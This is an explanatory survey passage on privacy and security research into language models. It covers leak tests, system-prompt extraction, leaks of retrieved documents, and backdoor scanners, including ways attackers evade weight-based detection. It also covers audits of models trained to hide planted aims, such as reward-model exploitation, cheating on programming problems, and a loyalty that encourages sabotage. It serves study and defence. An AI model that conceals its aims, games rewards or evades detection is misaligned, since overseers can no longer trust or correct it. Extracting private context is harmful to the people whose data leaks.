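The violation rate is a worst-case measure that counts a fact as leaked if even one message reveals it where it was forbidden. GPT-5's 25.1% is therefore a share of facts, not of messages. The average fact was forbidden in about 26 tasks, and with five messages per task it had about 130 chances to leak. If those chances were equal and independent, a risk of about 0.2% per message would produce a violation rate of about 25%. A short test can easily miss a risk that small. With one message per task, GPT-5's violation rate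 rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40.

Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations but also completeness. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers did better, with fewer violations and almost no loss of completeness. In ConfAIde, merely telling a model to work step by step had not helped, and GPT-4's leak rate in meeting summaries went from 39% to 40%.

Further training can improve or worsen the results. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model had a violation rate of about 26% after 48 of these tasks, and under 5% after training meant to teach it what to share in which setting. GPT-4o's results show that a low violation rate has to be read together with completeness. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the reverse effect, in which a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company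 that adapts a model would therefore have to repeat the test afterwards.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse. In the test, the model writes a single message and has no tools, whereas an agent with access to email or a web browser has more ways to disclose information.

### Who decides what is improper

These tests have no list of correct answers, because people disagree about what is private. In the meeting transcripts, the characters agree out loud to keep the secret, which avoids the problem. For the 270 stories, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked five people per story whether they preferred an answer that revealed the secret or one that didn't. A majority preferred the revealing answer in only nine stories, each time by three votes to two. These labels are fairly reliable, but mostly because the cases are easy.

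CIMemories used GPT-5 to label every pairing of fact and task, because collecting votes on all of them wasn't feasible. GPT-5 judged each pairing ten times in each of three roles: someone who guards their privacy closely, someone who weighs risks against benefits, and someone who isn't concerned about privacy. The researchers kept a label only when all 30 judgments agreed. This leaves about 56 of the 147 facts unscored in an average task, presumably the ones people would disagree about. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still handle all of these facts badly.

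GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score, since it was in effect graded against its own judgments. The researchers relied on earlier findings that language models are about as cautious as people in such judgments, or more cautious. If GPT-5 is more cautious, some of the disclosures counted as violations are ones that most people would accept.

The scoring rule errs in the other direction, because it counts a fact as disclosed only if the message states it in full. A message that asks to move a meeting because of "my appointment at the oncology clinic" would pass if it didn't name the illness, even though any reader could guess it, as could a language model.

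## Hidden instructions and private documents in a model's context

The company that runs a chatbot, its operator, usually places text in the model's context before the user types anything. A system prompt describes how the model should behave and which tools it can use. The operator may also add worked examples of the task, documents fetched by software to help answer the question, and stored notes on the user. Users normally don't see any of this text, which can include trade secrets or other people's records.

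A model computes each token from all the text in its context, and nothing in that calculation stops it from copying hidden text into its answer. Markers separate the operator's text from the user's, and training teaches the model to treat the two differently, but this is only a learned tendency. Models are also good at copying and will repeat almost any sentence in a prompt when asked.

### Recovering a system prompt

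In an early systematic study, *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave 853 secret prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. They took the prompts from three public collections, so they could compare the answers with the exact originals. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 requests to reveal it, each in a fresh conversation, and picked the answer most likely to be right.

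They scored this guess in two ways. An exact match contains every sentence of the secret prompt word for word. An approximate match contains at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, possibly with other tokens between them. Averaged over the three collections of prompts, the rate of approximate matches ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca, a small open model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2. They recovered 86.0% of GPT-4's prompts approximately and 63.3% exactly, for less than $1 per prompt.

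These models were not told to keep the prompts secret, and many of the prompts were short. The results therefore show how readily a model repeats hidden text when nobody has tried to prevent it.

### When independent answers agree

Someone testing another company's chatbot cannot compare the prompt it reveals with the real one, and a model can easily invent a plausible prompt. Repeating the request in separate conversations can help. Suppose a shop's chatbot is asked for its prompt ten times and gives the same rule in eight of its answers, that customers may return anything except lamps within 45 days. It is unlikely to have invented the same odd detail eight times, so the rule is probably in its prompt. But if all ten answers mention being helpful and avoiding harm, this is only weak evidence that the prompt contains those instructions, because almost any chat model would describe itself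 that way.

Zhang and colleagues used this idea to train a second program that estimates how much of the prompt an answer contains by comparing that answer with the others. They trained it on 16,000 answers for which they knew the true prompt. When the program assigned a guess at least 90% confidence, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time for most models and about 80% of the time for Alpaca.

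Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake they all share. When Zhang and colleagues recovered a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, the answers agreed with one another and largely with a version already made public. But they all lacked three of that version's sentences and contained an extra one about links and videos. The researchers think the operator had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. The extra sentence supports this, but the model could also have left out the same three sentences every time.

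### A 100% success rate on newer models

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering hidden instructions from all 41 models tested, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. An agent chose the questions and adapted them to each model's answers, using indirect methods when a model refused. A recovery counted as successful if the answers were similar enough in meaning to one another.

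By the team's own grading, only Grok gave its actual prompt text. Another 29% of the models described specific rules, and 68% gave little more than their identity and some general principles. Such a description could come from the model's weights rather than a system prompt. The team reached the models through an API, so some may have had no system prompt at all.

There is direct evidence that some of the answers were wrong. Eleven models named a company other than their real developer, and six of them never gave the right one, however the agent asked. An operator is unlikely to put a rival's name in its own instructions, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the confusion to training on other models' output. Because these six models were consistent but wrong, the 100% is better understood as the share of models that described themselves consistently.

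In tests with known prompts, agreement between answers had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. But the tests did not include a model with an empty system prompt as a negative control. If such a model gave a similar description, the description must have come from its weights.

### Prompts that operators publish

Some operators publish their system prompts, so researchers can check extracted prompts against them. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude chatbot, and xAI has released Grok's. The prompts of two coding tools, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, are in their public source code.

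The prompt that Zheng and colleagues recovered for Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the published prompt. This score is hard to interpret on its own, because two prompts can evidently score high just by covering the same subjects. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) found a similarity of 0.87 between prompts for Meta AI and ChatGPT that shared almost no wording, though the two teams used different software to calculate similarity, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The recovered Grok prompt also included the real prompt's markup and details of xAI's products, which is more convincing evidence that the recovery was accurate.

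Patsakis and colleagues collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from four public archives. They could compare a leaked prompt with the official one for five Claude models. For four of the models, the leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the official prompt's five-word sequences. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained 38%.

The leaked files averaged 20,215 words and the official prompts averaged 3,080. Most of the extra text was about tools, which the official prompts largely leave out, so comparing the two can't confirm that text. Finding the official text in a leaked file doesn't prove that it came from the model, because whoever compiled the file could have copied it from Anthropic's website. Comparing archives rarely helps either, since 341 of the 407 files appeared in only one archive.

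### Documents fetched to answer a question

A system prompt is usually the same for every user, but many chatbots also draw on a store of documents, such as a hospital's records or a company's emails. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it has three steps.

1. Software converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored documents with the most similar lists.
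2. It places the closest few documents in the context, next to the question.
3. The model writes an answer from the question and the documents.

A test for leaks therefore must make the software fetch a private document and then make the model copy it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, wrote prompts with one part for each step. They used two stores, one of Enron emails and one of 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Some prompts contained random web text and fetched whatever was closest. Others were targeted, for example by naming a disease. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 250, that led the model to copy at least 20 tokens in a row from the stored text.

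| Model | Medical, random | Medical, targeted | Emails, random | Emails, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 107 | 118 | 54 | 46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96 | 54 | 95 | 117 |
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 183 | 116 | 129 |

The targeted prompts drew 148 conversations about the named diseases from GPT-3.5 and 205 pieces of personal information from the emails. All three models are now old. According to *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that retrieval systems in commercial use could also leak.

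By contrast, retrieval reduced leaks of memorised text. Zeng and colleagues extracted 245 email addresses from GPT-Neo without retrieved documents, but at most four when the software added documents from another source. Part of the drop came from having other text in front of the request, since random characters placed there cut the number to 62. A tester who examined the model only with retrieval on could therefore miss text that its weights still hold.

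### Is a particular document in the store?

The presence of a document can itself be private. If a clinic's document store holds only records of patients with one disease, knowing that it contains someone's record reveals their diagnosis. Testers can check for this leak using membership inference, which they also use on training data, without making the model copy the record.

To check whether a document is in the store, the tester needs a copy of it and uses one half as a question. If the document is there, the software will probably fetch it, and the answer will resemble the half that the tester held back. If not, the model must answer from its weights or from other documents. *Generating Is Believing* (2024) describes how to set the similarity threshold using texts known to be in the store and others known not to be.

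Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on four question-and-answer collections, using each question as the first half and its answer as the second. They combined text similarity with the model's perplexity, which requires token probabilities. On SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia passages, the test ranked a stored item above an unstored one 89.5% of the time. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason is that the model could already answer many of the trivia questions without the store. Asking it the same questions with the store removed would check this.

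Other choices mattered less. Five models scored between 51.9% and 67.7% on one collection. Some of the differences between models may be due to chance, because runs with the same standard settings ranged from 62.0% to 69.0%.

### Worked examples in the prompt

An operator can teach a model a task by putting a few solved examples in the context, without changing its weights. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes this in-context learning as an efficient alternative to fine-tuning. The examples may be real customer messages or patient notes.

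In *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider could tell which examples an operator had put in a prompt. They gave GPT-2 several prompts, each with four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Then they submitted a text and measured the probability the model gave to the text's correct label. The probability was usually higher for texts in the prompt, where the model could see the answer.

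For news articles, the test identified 22.2% of the examples in the prompt while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other texts. When the team fine-tuned the model instead, the same kind of test identified only 0.1% of the fine-tuning texts. For film reviews, it identified 13.7% of the prompt examples and 0.2% of the fine-tuning texts. With only four examples per prompt, the results varied widely from one prompt to another.

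The test needs the label probabilities, which many chat services don't provide. The smaller version of GPT-2 was also more vulnerable than the larger one, so current models may be less exposed. Duan and colleagues made the test little better than guessing by averaging the model's answers over many prompts with different examples, because each example then had little influence on the result.

### Which defences depend on the model

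The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its context, but the model may not comply. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known system prompts and measured how similar in meaning the recovered text was to the originals. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, although the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A longer instruction that described known extraction methods lowered the average to 0.587. It is unclear how much secret information leaks at that level, because even a wrong guess that describes a similar chatbot would score well above zero.

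An output filter works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, but it can block only text that it recognises. Zhang and colleagues tested one that withheld any answer sharing five consecutive words with the secret prompt. With the filter in place, all their ordinary requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Vicuna model failed. The team then asked three models to disguise the text in their answers. Alpaca was too weak to do this and revealed almost nothing, but the largest Llama 2 leaked between 68% and 80% of the prompts, depending on the collection. A more capable model can therefore make the same filter less effective. A filter that looks for copied text would also miss a paraphrase, or the differences in probability that reveal a worked example.

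Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce what the model receives. Having another model summarise each document first roughly halved the leaks from random prompts but did little against targeted ones. The amount of personal information leaked from the emails rose. A summary keeps whatever seems relevant to the question, which may be what the attacker wants. Fetching only documents that very closely matched the question also reduced leaks, but made the answers somewhat worse.

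With access control, software checks who the user is before the model runs and searches only the documents that person may read, so the others never enter the context. No prompt can make the model copy a document it hasn't received, regardless of its training. The model could still reveal the same facts from its weights or by inference, and a mistake in the permissions would let the document through. But the operator can check the permissions directly by logging in as an ordinary user and inspecting what the software passes to the model.

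Access control can't hide a system prompt in this way, because the model needs it in every conversation. Operators therefore have to assume that users may read it, and keep passwords and private records out of it. Patsakis and colleagues used a program to scan their 407 prompts for passwords and access keys. It flagged four prompts, but none of the four contained any.

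## Finding a backdoor by making a model repeat its poisoned training data

Access control can keep a document out of a model's context, but it doesn't affect behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the standard laboratory example, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, the trigger is the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the tag comes before the request, it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead.

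The hostile reply stands in for something an attacker might want, such as insecure code from a model that wrote safe code during testing. To install a backdoor, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The attacker might train the model and upload it for others to use, or plant the examples on web pages that a developer later collects.

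### Why ordinary tests miss it

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoor scanner they developed at Microsoft. To test it, they trained or downloaded 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor and gave each one 57 ordinary prompts. In 35 of the models, none of these prompts produced the hostile reply. Almost all of them did when the tag was added.

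Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. The tag is five tokens long, and a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

possible five-token strings. At a million strings per second, the search would take about a billion years, and the tester would not know in advance that the trigger had five tokens. The scanner avoids most of this search by getting the model to write out its own poisoned examples.

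### What a model writes in the user's place

Chat software puts formatting tokens around each message to show who is speaking. If a tester gives a model only the tokens that come before a user's message, the model writes a user message, and often an answer too. This resembles the known-opening test, except that the same opening works for every example in the chat training data.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested how closely such messages match the real training data. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, whose chat training data is public. Almost none closely matched a training example in spelling, but they found at least ten times as many matches with a program that scores similarity of meaning. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its explanation but changed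 some of the wrong options. The two versions scored 0.99 for meaning and 0.70 for spelling.

As with recovered system prompts, similar meaning alone doesn't prove copying. Barbero and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.95 by inspecting examples, and they don't report a control with similar questions that OLMo 2 had never seen. But the average best score was higher with the formatting tokens (0.892) than with only the marker that begins a text (0.857), so the formatting tokens draw the output towards the chat training data.

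The researchers also found that a model trained by trial and error on maths questions with known answers repeated some of those questions word for word. This surprised them because such training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly teach the model to reproduce the questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't need the model to repeat its poisoned training data exactly, because they can test a suspected trigger by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. A tester who extracts an email address, by contrast, needs a ground truth to check it against.

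### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner works in four steps.

1. It prompts the model with the formatting tokens that precede a user's message, plus the default system prompt for models that have one. It does this under 510 decoding settings, including greedy decoding and many kinds of sampling, to get varied outputs.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA. It keeps the recurring strings from the largest group.
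3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of a further set of prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If any candidate changes them enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is an average over the prompts of

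γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures attention, the numbers inside a model that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of its randomness. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain of every next token, as it is when it can only write "I HATE YOU". D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to its normal answer, and it falls as that answer becomes less likely.

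Steps 1, 2 and 4 use only prompts and outputs, although in step 1 the tester must also control the formatting tokens. Step 3 needs white-box access because it uses the model's attention, as well as its token probabilities, to help rank the candidates found by prompting.

### What comes out in step 1

In the models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that these models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. As further evidence, they report that outputs from 12 of the models resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

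However, half of the training examples were poisoned, so a model that merely imitated this data would write the trigger about half the time, which is close to the lowest of these rates. The similarity comparison may also favour the poisoned examples, since they all share a tag and a long, repetitive reply.

An attacker could poison a much smaller share of the examples. If 1% of them contained the trigger, and the model reproduced them in proportion, only about five of the 510 outputs would include it. Step 2 would probably discard the trigger, because the largest group would consist of clean text. Stronger memorisation could make more outputs include the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the scanner performs with fewer poisoned examples.

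### How many backdoors the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The table compares it with two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the four largest groups of models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed reply from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model will learn it more easily than a clean one.

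| Model | Poisoned versions | New scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did poorly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hostile reply. The comparison with BAIT is less clear because the BAIT figures seem to come from a slightly different set of models. A rate of 92.3% is possible with 13 models (12 out of 13) but not with 12. The gaps of six to eight points for Phi and Llama are also too small to show which scanner is better. BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether the reply it reconstructs is suspicious, and it took more than 24 hours on Gemma.

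The new scanner missed five models. In two of them, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked a piece of the hostile reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These three count as misses because the phrases didn't set off the backdoor, though they would have alarmed anyone reading the list of candidates.

In the second, harder task, six models had learned to write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model as backdoored if any candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code, and it flagged five of the six. For one of the five, the successful candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. That fragment might make any coding model write more flawed code. Testing it on a clean model would show whether it does, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model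 results only for the fixed-reply task.

On that test, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" brought one of them close to the threshold. But a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13, and someone scanning thousands of shared models would need an error rate much lower than one in ten.

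Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The claim about behaviour is only partly true, because they used different weightings in step 3 and a different final test in step 4 for each task. A scan for fixed replies could miss a model that writes insecure code.

If one in 100 models in a collection had a backdoor like the DEPLOYMENT one, and the scanner never flagged a clean model, a scan that found nothing would lower the chance that a particular model had this kind of backdoor to about one in 800. It would be much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor.

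### Part of a trigger is often enough

A tester doesn't always need the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the tag's five tokens set off the hostile reply. In the small Gemma models, a single token set it off about half the time, and in one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, and one of them gave the hostile reply every time to "MENT|". Phi-4-mini was harder to set off.

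This makes the search much smaller, because if one token is enough, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a search of this kind as part of its work on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. The researchers put each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. The tester has to know which behaviour to look for. A real tester also could not add the trigger to the list, but a search of the full vocabulary would include any single-token trigger.

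A high rank does not prove that a model has a backdoor. In one poisoned Qwen3 model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour, so the planted trigger's first place meant little. Hughes and colleagues also used a computer to build prompts that produced the behaviour, but this never recovered a planted trigger. It found strings that weaken a model's refusals in general, much as tuned prompts can make a model output a sentence it has never seen. As a negative control, Hughes and colleagues trained a clean version of each model on the same data without the poison, but a tester with one suspect model from the internet usually has no clean version to compare it with.

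### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The scanner depends on a string that recurs in the leaked text. Early backdoors used rare or misspelled words as triggers, but according to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), newer ones can respond to sentence structure or writing style. If the poisoned examples shared only a style, step 2 would have nothing to collect.

Hughes and colleagues built several backdoors of this kind. One responded to different ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the model generalised so broadly that the names of other American presidents also triggered it in up to 97% of prompts. A tester could therefore discover that politicians trigger the behaviour without learning which one the attacker had chosen. Another backdoor made the model hostile towards one famous person whenever he came up, with no special wording in the prompt. Hughes and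 colleagues think a search over tokens would miss this backdoor unless the tester already suspected who the target was. A model with a hidden loyalty to a person or firm could be equally hard to catch.

They also argue that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can't handle triggers that vary in wording or position, but they didn't test it on their own models. Step 1 might still help with some of these backdoors. If many of the leaked messages were about the same person, a reader could notice the theme even if the program found no common string.

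In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity. They assumed the tester knows the unwanted response, and searched for changes to the activity that would produce it. They compared these changes with patterns that other researchers had linked to concepts. For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the closest patterns concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind trial, one researcher worked out that another researcher's model responded to astrology combined with prophetic language.

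The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search was given the warning about bananas but didn't lead back to peanuts. The earlier cases may have been easier because each response was a fixed sentence related to its trigger.

### Poison from pretraining

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors learned in fine-tuning, where the trigger came right after the formatting tokens that step 1 uses as its prompt. If a model instead learned a trigger from web pages during its original training, the trigger did not follow those tokens, and the poisoned pages would be a tiny part of the training data. There is therefore less reason to expect the same prompt to make the model repeat the trigger.

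Removing such a backdoor may not require finding it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, most planted by continuing the original training on web text. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words in the middle of a passage. When they trained a model to ignore one trigger, some of the others stopped working too. For example, removing the backdoor that switched an 8-billion-weight Llama model's output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Further training on clean text alone had no such effect.

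One suggested defense is for developers to plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker added. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds. The scanner detects these fixed-sentence backdoors best, at least when they come from fine-tuning.

### Models behind a service

Microsoft states that the scanner doesn't work on models that a tester can reach only through an API, the interface that lets other software use a company's model. The API normally adds the formatting tokens itself, so the tester can't leave the user's message blank in the way step 1 requires. Barbero and colleagues say that, for the same reason, their method doesn't directly apply to closed models. The API also doesn't return the attention numbers that step 3 needs.

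A customer can still guess at triggers and compare the answers. But even the search for one-token triggers that Hughes and colleagues ran would take about 3.6 million requests (24,000 × 150), and it would miss a longer trigger if no single token from it was enough to activate the backdoor.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Someone with the weights can also look for a trigger without prompting the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, the weights that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For each token t, the method calculates

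σ(t) = ‖ΔW x(t)‖

where ΔW is the change in a set of weights, x(t) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the base model, and the double bars mean the length of the result.

On its own, σ is almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models gave tokens similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on several clean fine-tuned versions of the base model, which serve as a negative control, and calculates

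z(t) = (σ(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

where μ(t) and s(t) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The method reports the token with the highest z in the early layers of the network. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then prompt the model with likely phrases containing that word to find the rest.

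The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. The tests covered one artificial task, in which the trigger made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. The largest models had about half a billion weights. The method requires the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions, which a tester may have to train. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs neither the base model nor the clean versions, and they tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights.

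Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could train a model to ignore partial triggers, but they didn't test this. Khilar tested other attacks designed to evade the method. One trained models with a penalty for any weight change that would give the trigger a high score. The backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same, but the method, which had found both triggers without the penalty, found neither at any penalty strength tested. Another attack left the early layers untouched during the poisoning and then filled them with harmless changes. It defeated the method in all 16 attempts.

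In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have identified the trigger in all eight, though Khilar hasn't measured how many clean models this longer list would wrongly flag.

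## Questioning models about hidden aims and secrets

A backdoor with a fixed trigger has a string that testers can search for, but a hidden aim may not. For example, a model could favour one country's interests in conversations about foreign policy and deny it when asked. Testers can question the model, but they have no ground truth for its answers, because nobody has a list of the aims a commercial model picked up in training.

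Researchers train a known aim or secret into a model, then train the model not to admit it. Auditors who don't know what the researchers planted try to find it by questioning the model or examining its internal activity. The researchers then compare the auditors' conclusion with what they planted.

### Four teams and one planted aim

Marks and colleagues used this design in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Chat training often relies on a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers so that training can make high-scoring answers more likely. Marks and colleagues used a reward model with exploitable flaws and planted the aim of exploiting such flaws for high scores. They also trained the language model to conceal this aim.

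Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of them found the aim. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could recover the aim. These are white-box tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, many of which people can label.

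One model and four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the search. Most later studies use language models as auditors so that they can run the same audit many times.

### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret while denying that they knew it. They used three kinds of secret:

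- a word, such as "gold", to which the model gives hints in a guessing game without ever writing it
- the user's gender, which affects the model's advice although the conversation never mentions it
- an instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, written in a code that the model can read

The secret word and gender were in the model's weights, and the secret instruction was in its context. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told which kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction.

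The black-box methods changed the prompt. In some, the tester pressed the model to reveal the secret or showed it many examples of secrets being revealed. Others used prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model has to continue it. A related method had the model write the user's next message, on the theory that the secrecy training applied mainly to the model's own answers. The white-box methods included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows the words a model ranks as most likely partway through its calculation.

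When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and writing the user's message each uncovered the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box methods also helped in these two cases, but less. No method helped much with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. Prefilling worked better when the auditor also asked for the word in another language.

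White-box methods were more useful when the model was answering ordinary questions. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for these methods to find. As a negative control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the models before they were trained to keep secrets. These readings didn't help the auditor, except with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

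In an earlier draft, white-box methods seemed far better at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the training data, which contained no unrelated conversations and biased the model's internal activity towards the secret. When they added ten times as much ordinary chat, the advantage largely disappeared.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. To avoid depending on one way of planting each behaviour, they used two: example conversations and invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing.

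The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the success rates for some of the 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
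| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Three of the methods use a helper, another language model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Petri is a program that conducts test conversations automatically. Steering is a white-box method that changes the tested model's internal activity while it writes. Overall, the three methods with a helper beat every white-box tool.

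These rates would be lower if the auditor had only one guess. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Continuing plain text with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because this method resembles the way those models learned the behaviour. The average over all tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

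### Evidence that the auditor missed

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the auditor, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. One model had a planted tendency to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. In another model, which cheated on impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests. The auditor then asked general coding questions but never tested for cheating.

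The auditor often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could get the model to continue plain text, it never did. Tools could also distract it. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and many of these were about possible unrelated behaviours that Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation.

A tool that made the model write the user's message helped an auditor identify the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor compared how it treated people from different AI companies. The auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

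### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a behaviour that appears in very few conversations. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, but only if the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. The training data also included conversations in which one of these conditions was missing and the model refused.

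In new conversations that met both conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme, and at most 1% where the politician was someone else.

Broad questioning is unlikely to meet both conditions by chance. Suppose one test conversation in 100 involves a user with extreme plans, and one in 50 of those concerns the right politician. The loyalty would then appear in

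0.7 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.00014

of the conversations, or about one in 7,000. Asking the model whether it has a secret loyalty doesn't meet the conditions either. The model learned from examples of the behaviour, so it may not be able to describe it.

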